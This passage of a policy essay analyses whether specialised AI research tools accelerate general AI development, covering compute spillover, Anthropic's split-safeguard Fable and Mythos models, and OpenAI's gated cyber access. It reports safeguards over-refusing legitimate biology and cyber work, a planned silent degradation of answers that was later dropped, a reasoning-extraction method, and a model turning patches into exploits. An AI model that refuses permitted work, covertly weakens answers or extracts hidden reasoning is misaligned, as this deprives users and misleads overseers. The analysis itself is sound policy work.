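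The acceleration may be confined to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing training code run faster. Some of those gains are limited. If the low-level code that runs on the processors is already 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. An agent that is very good at such optimisation could therefore cause a burst of progress that stalls when other parts of the work become the constraint. But it might also find a method that helps models learn in unfamiliar settings, which would spread the gain to general capabilities.

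### Copied designs

Whether a tool's design gets copied depends on how general it is and whether outsiders can see it, and has little to do with how many people use the tool. A developer of coding agents has no use for criteria for judging clinical trials, but a better way to brief subagents would interest almost anyone who builds agents. Others can often reproduce such a design cheaply because they don't have to train a model.

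The size of a research tool's builder is a poor guide to how much the tool speeds up AI in general. Karpathy's loop is short enough to read in an afternoon, and anyone with a suitable processor can run it. Anthropic evidently thinks that methods are worth hiding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying of the redactions in METR's report that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The hidden methods may concern training more than scaffolds, and McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. Still, his worry makes sense only if rivals lack some of the ideas as well as the money.

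A small builder can reply that the large laboratories would soon have found the same design. This is often plausible for a simple loop, since many people are trying to improve agents at once. In that case, publishing the design brings progress forward by however long someone else would have taken to find it, and probably helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

Some builders want other developers to copy their designs. Forethought discusses efforts to promote safer ways of building AI, such as using scaffolded agents instead of agents trained end to end, and warns that advancing a whole approach may affect overall AI progress more than working on a single application does. This problem applied to Ought, which hoped that large developers would adopt Elicit's design. Wider adoption would have given Ought more influence over the safety of AI, but it might also have sped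 up AI more.

### Revenue and investment

A research tool's revenue depends almost entirely on how popular it is. When a drug company uses an agent to review trials, part of what it pays goes to the developer of the underlying model, which can spend the money on training. The developer earns as much from this customer as from one who uses the same amount of computation to build a rival model. Restricting the product to medicine does not stop this revenue, and may increase it if the restriction leads more hospitals and drug companies to buy the product.

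A small tool, though, adds very little to a developer's revenue. Suppose a builder pays $2 million a year to a developer with $20 billion in revenue, which is 0.01 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the developer's training compute rose in proportion to its revenue, the builder's payments would put it about half an hour ahead of where it would otherwise be. Even this overstates the effect, because much of the payment covers the cost of running the model. On the same assumptions, a product that brought in a tenth of the developer's revenue would put it more than three weeks ahead. The comparison with the laboratories' own spending is therefore a good answer to the worry about revenue, unless the tool becomes one of the developer's main sources of income.

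A tool's effect on investment is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. A tool can influence those expectations without earning much. If a small company showed an agent making a medical discovery by itself, investors might put more money into every AI developer, including those whose models the agent didn't use. The effect depends on how impressive and well known the success is. The tool's design matters only indirectly, because an agent that appears to replace a scientist will attract more attention than one that keeps good records.

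A small tool can therefore have a larger effect through investment than its revenue suggests. But investors see demonstrations every week, and most barely change what they believe. A successful tool may also draw talented people away from work on frontier models, and Forethought expects the net effect of something like automated negotiation to be very small.

### Weighing the spillover

In their first appendix for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people building a tool far from AI research should usually base their decisions on something other than its effect on AI progress. Someone building a tool for automated negotiation, for example, could consider whether it would help laboratories or governments avoid a race. But someone building a tool for automated research has to weigh how much it might speed up AI against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

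Their comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let $B$ be the benefit of having the tool earlier, $d$ the time by which it brings forward advanced AI, and $v$ the value of having that much more time to prepare, per unit of time. Building the tool is worthwhile if

$$B > d \times v$$

Suppose an agent produces safety results six months sooner but brings advanced AI forward by one week. Someone who wants as much time as possible before advanced AI could still support the agent if those results would improve preparations more than an extra week would. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that some tools will be worth supporting on these grounds, however much someone dislikes faster AI. They add that going without useful applications will do more harm as AI shapes more of the world.

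The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the people who estimate $B$ are often the builders. A builder may also describe the market differently on the two sides of the inequality. To show that $d$ is small, the builder says that someone else would soon have given AI researchers an equivalent tool. But if doctors or safety researchers would also soon have had one, $B$ is small too. Forethought acknowledges this problem in its second appendix, warning that market forces may outweigh a small builder's investment, or that the investment may only displace work the market would have paid for anyway.

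The builder can make both claims consistently if one group would otherwise wait much longer than the other for a similar tool. AI laboratories have money and build their own agents, so they might have an equivalent within weeks. A committee that writes treatment guidelines, or a small group working on AI safety, might wait two years because there are too few customers like them. The same general agent would then bring forward the neglected use by two years and AI development by a few weeks. Its effect would be differential even though its design favoured neither use, but only if the builder got it to the people the market had neglected.

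## Which design choices change what a research tool is used for

Giving neglected users access to a general agent can make its effect differential, but critics doubt that the product's features change which kinds of work it speeds up. A feature could do so by adding help in the chosen field, as good criteria for judging clinical trials do, or by withholding help elsewhere, as a refusal to discuss language-model training would.

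Withholding has a ceiling, because a refused user can go to another product. If the tool would perform at level $q$ on the user's task and the best alternative performs at level $g$, a refusal costs the user at most

$$\max(0,\ q-g)$$

plus the trouble of switching. In the invented scores for a clinical scaffold, the newer model scored 71 on reviews of machine-learning papers with that scaffold and 70 with a plain one. A builder who locked out every AI researcher would cost them one point, since they could rent the same model elsewhere. The scaffold gives clinical reviewers 8 points. A builder who rents a model therefore has more influence through what the tool adds than through what it refuses. The model's developer can withhold more, because its customers may find nothing as good elsewhere.

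### Corpora, workflows and datasets

When a builder lets an agent search only clinical trials, the model gets passages about medicine and little else. The choice of documents can decide who benefits, as it probably did for the Elicit user looking for alignment papers. A medical corpus adds less if a general agent could find the same documents. Abstracts of trials are mostly free online, but many full texts cost money and hospital records are private. Leaving computer science out of the corpus withholds almost nothing, because most machine-learning papers are free to read. Users can also upload whatever the corpus lacks if the product accepts files, as Elicit's Research Agent now does.

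A fixed workflow narrows a tool further. The iron agent applies the same four questions to every abstract, including whether the study was a randomised trial, so it would be of little use to an engineer reviewing papers on training methods. But the engineer can use the same model in a general agent and have it write more suitable questions. A physician can do that too, so the workflow's main advantage is that it applies the same tested steps every time and records them.

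Workflows restrict use much more when customers have no other way to reach the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic otherwise offers only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, every customer on the company's enterprise plan can use Claude Security. They benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't simply ask it to write an attack.

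Even so, a patch can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defensive workflow controls what its own model does, but people can still use the results for attacks.

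Training on specialised data can produce a model that has little use outside its field. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute with Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that generate genomes. Sixteen of the models' designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These models could do great harm if misused, but they can't help an engineer debug a training run. Specialised data probably comes closest of these design choices to confining a capability to one field.

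A general chatbot may be able to operate a specialised model, even though it can't easily replace one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 used open-source design and folding tools to create proteins that bind to chosen targets. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic chose what to report, though two outside organisations did the laboratory tests. Anyone with a capable general agent can therefore use specialised tools like these if the developers publish them.

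AI engineering is also part of other sciences. Mythos 5.1 wrote custom code for graphics processors that made seven open-source biology models, including two versions of Evo 2, run up to 2.5 times as fast. Engineers use the same skill to make language models cheaper to run. Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, trained a neural network to map a third of Venus from old radar images. A tool for biologists or planetary scientists that refused all machine-learning work could not do jobs like these.

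### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, provide the clearest evidence about withholding. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but automatic classifiers check each request and can pass it to a weaker Opus model. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. The table combines the launch announcement with Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

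| Field | Fable 5.1 answers | Fable 5.1 passes to an Opus model | Vetted access to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Elementary biology and medical questions | Research and development, including much virology, toxicology and drug design | A programme for life scientists has its first participants |
| Cybersecurity | Searches for vulnerabilities in source code | Penetration testing, writing attacks, scanning compiled programs | Anthropic plans to add it to an existing programme for defenders |
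| Building AI | Most AI research and development | Some frontier work, such as distributed training infrastructure and chip design | Neither programme covers this |

The two products have identical weights, so any difference in their performance comes from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable scored 55.8 per cent with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 60.9. The effect is larger within the restricted fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the classifiers did not intervene, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

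The classifiers are software around the model, so they are part of the scaffold. They show that a scaffold can limit a model to an older model's level in some fields while leaving it at full strength in others, without changing the weights. If the critics mean that product design can't change what a model does for its users, they are wrong. But this design works because Anthropic controls access to the weights.

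Refusals also block work that a developer would like to support. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development. It has narrowed the restrictions since June. The biology safeguards now interfere with harmless elementary and medical questions 85 per cent less often than at launch, and Claude Code users can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Research biologists still need vetted access to use the full model.

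OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version does defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but won't create exploits. OpenAI is initially reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers, and plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders (*Path to Astra*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them.

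Astra's safeguards are imprecise too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that they may flag legitimate activity. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Vetting also suits OpenAI commercially because, according to Fortune, the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

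These restrictions become less effective as the alternatives improve. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone Anthropic or OpenAI refuses can download it instead. During that lag, though, vetted defenders can look for vulnerabilities with a better model than most attackers have.

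### A restriction on AI research itself

Anthropic's restriction on building AI is most directly relevant to whether a tool can avoid speeding up AI in general. In the June system card, the company said it worried about accelerating other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the classifiers enforce that rule against the customers most willing to break it.

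Anthropic originally planned to hide the restriction from users. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Fable would have answered the request itself while Anthropic made the answer less useful, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling". Fortune reported that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asked or refuse openly. A researcher who got a poor result also could not have known whether the method or the weakened model had caused it. Within 48 hours, Anthropic switched to visible refusals that pass the request to an Opus model.

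Another objection also applies to the visible version. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that no clear border separates frontier model development from other AI research, including much safety research. Someone studying how deception emerges during training, for example, may need to build a pretraining pipeline. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another commentary, defends Anthropic's right to refuse such help, even if the company's motive is partly competitive.

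The share of traffic does not show how much the restriction slows anyone down, because a single blocked request might have saved a rival months or only minutes. The list of blocked tasks is short and leaves out much work that speeds up AI, such as searching the literature and analysing results. Karpathy's loop, which trains a small model on one processor, would probably be allowed too. Anthropic also still uses its own models to build their successors. The restriction therefore changes which developers get help more than it favours medicine over AI research.

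Open-weight models would limit the effect of even a far broader refusal. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, 16 points corresponded to the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic staff reported. If each point multiplies productivity by the same amount, 8 points correspond to a factor of two, or about 1.24 with Redwood's lower guess of 1.55 for the full 16. If all closed developers refused to help outsiders with any AI research, outsiders using open-weight models would work at between half and four fifths of their current speed, while the developers' own researchers would not be slowed.

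### What is left to a builder who buys access

A builder who pays for access to Fable 5.1 also gets its restrictions. Fable should not answer a request to design distributed training infrastructure, whether it comes through the iron agent or Anthropic's own app. The builder adds nothing by refusing the request again, and can't turn off a biology classifier that interferes with a physician's work.

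The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including search results and files, so a retrieved paper can cause a refusal even if the physician asked an ordinary question. Through Anthropic's API, the agent then receives a reason for the refusal but no answer, unless the builder has arranged for another model to take over. Suppose the agent is screening three hundred abstracts on iron poisoning and eight trigger the toxicology safeguards. The builder can leave those eight to the physician or send them to an Opus model. If Opus judges them, two models of different ability will have applied the same criteria, so the record of the review should show which model judged each paper.

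Builders can still choose their customers and monitor them, as Ought promised to do, and they have a growing legal reason to do so. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by a law firm, says that from 12 November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product. It warns that a company may face consequences for its users' behaviour, and suggests checking that its own terms deal with this. A service with hundreds of thousands of accounts can't know every customer the way a firm that sells only to committees writing treatment guidelines can.

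A builder's vetting of users matters most when the tool offers something they can't get elsewhere, such as private patient records or a model trained on unpublished genomes. It does little to slow AI researchers, who can still rent the underlying model.

### Keeping the model fixed

A builder who stays on an older model to avoid spreading frontier capabilities makes the tool worse in every field, including the one it was built for. In the invented scores, the older model reached 65 on clinical reviews with the specialist scaffold, while the newer model reached 70 with a plain one, so clinical reviewers would do better to switch. If the newer model's 20-point advantage over the older one built up evenly over a year, the scaffold's 15-point lead would disappear after nine months. After that, the builder would keep only customers who cared more about records or private documents than about accuracy.

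The builder may also be unable to stay on the same model. When a provider retires a model, every tool that rents it must switch to another. A provider can also withdraw a model suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after announcing Fable 5, Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals. To comply, it suspended the model for all customers, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts. An agent that depended on Fable 5 would have stopped working in June, though Anthropic was offering the model again by September.

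Even when the weights stay the same, the provider can change the software around them. After Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August, Fable began answering some questions that had previously gone to an Opus model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from keeping the record of Claude's reasoning after editing earlier parts of a conversation. People had used this method to extract the reasoning, so the change makes it harder to use a scaffold's transcripts to improve another model. Once the restriction applies to everyone, Anthropic expects it to disrupt a small number of customers' own integrations, which could include scaffolds that rewrite the context during a long run.

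An open-weight model avoids these problems, because no provider can withdraw or alter the builder's copy, and the builder need not pay a frontier developer. However, open-weight models lag in capability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two, in which case a measured lag of four months would be closer to eight.

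A builder who switches to each new open-weight model stays about that far behind, while one who never switches falls further behind every month. Neither choice keeps anything from AI researchers, who can download the same weights. The models are also getting easier to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. The main benefit of open weights to the builder is control over when the tool changes, which matters for a review that someone may have to repeat later.

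### What a temporary lead is worth

Forethought accepts in its second appendix that it will be hard to give an application a large, lasting boost. New systems may be incompatible with an old tool or make it unnecessary, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Automation may also let someone else reproduce the work cheaply a few years later. Forethought therefore prefers projects with near-term results, and favours curating high-quality datasets over improving scaffolds for a particular model.

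A dataset may last longer than prompts, as in the case of the iron agent. Its prompts might compensate for one model's errors in reading tables, and would be useless once a new model read tables correctly. A collection of trials in which experts had marked each source of bias could still be used to test the new model or help train it. The collection does less to protect the builder's business, because the developer of a general model could use it too. But if that made the general model better at judging trials, physicians would keep the benefit even if they stopped using the builder's product.

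Forethought says a short acceleration can still be worthwhile because it may come at a crucial time or compound by helping the application advance further. Suppose an agent for reviewing vaccine trials is four months ahead of general products. In an ordinary year, the lead might save some committees a few weeks of work. If a pandemic began during those four months, the lead could help them recommend a vaccine sooner, and it wouldn't matter that a general model caught up afterwards.

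Forethought also recommends choosing work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or experiments on biological timescales. This supports the builders' case for working in medicine, because a new model can replace a set of prompts as soon as it is released but can't produce ten years of patient follow-up data that nobody has collected.
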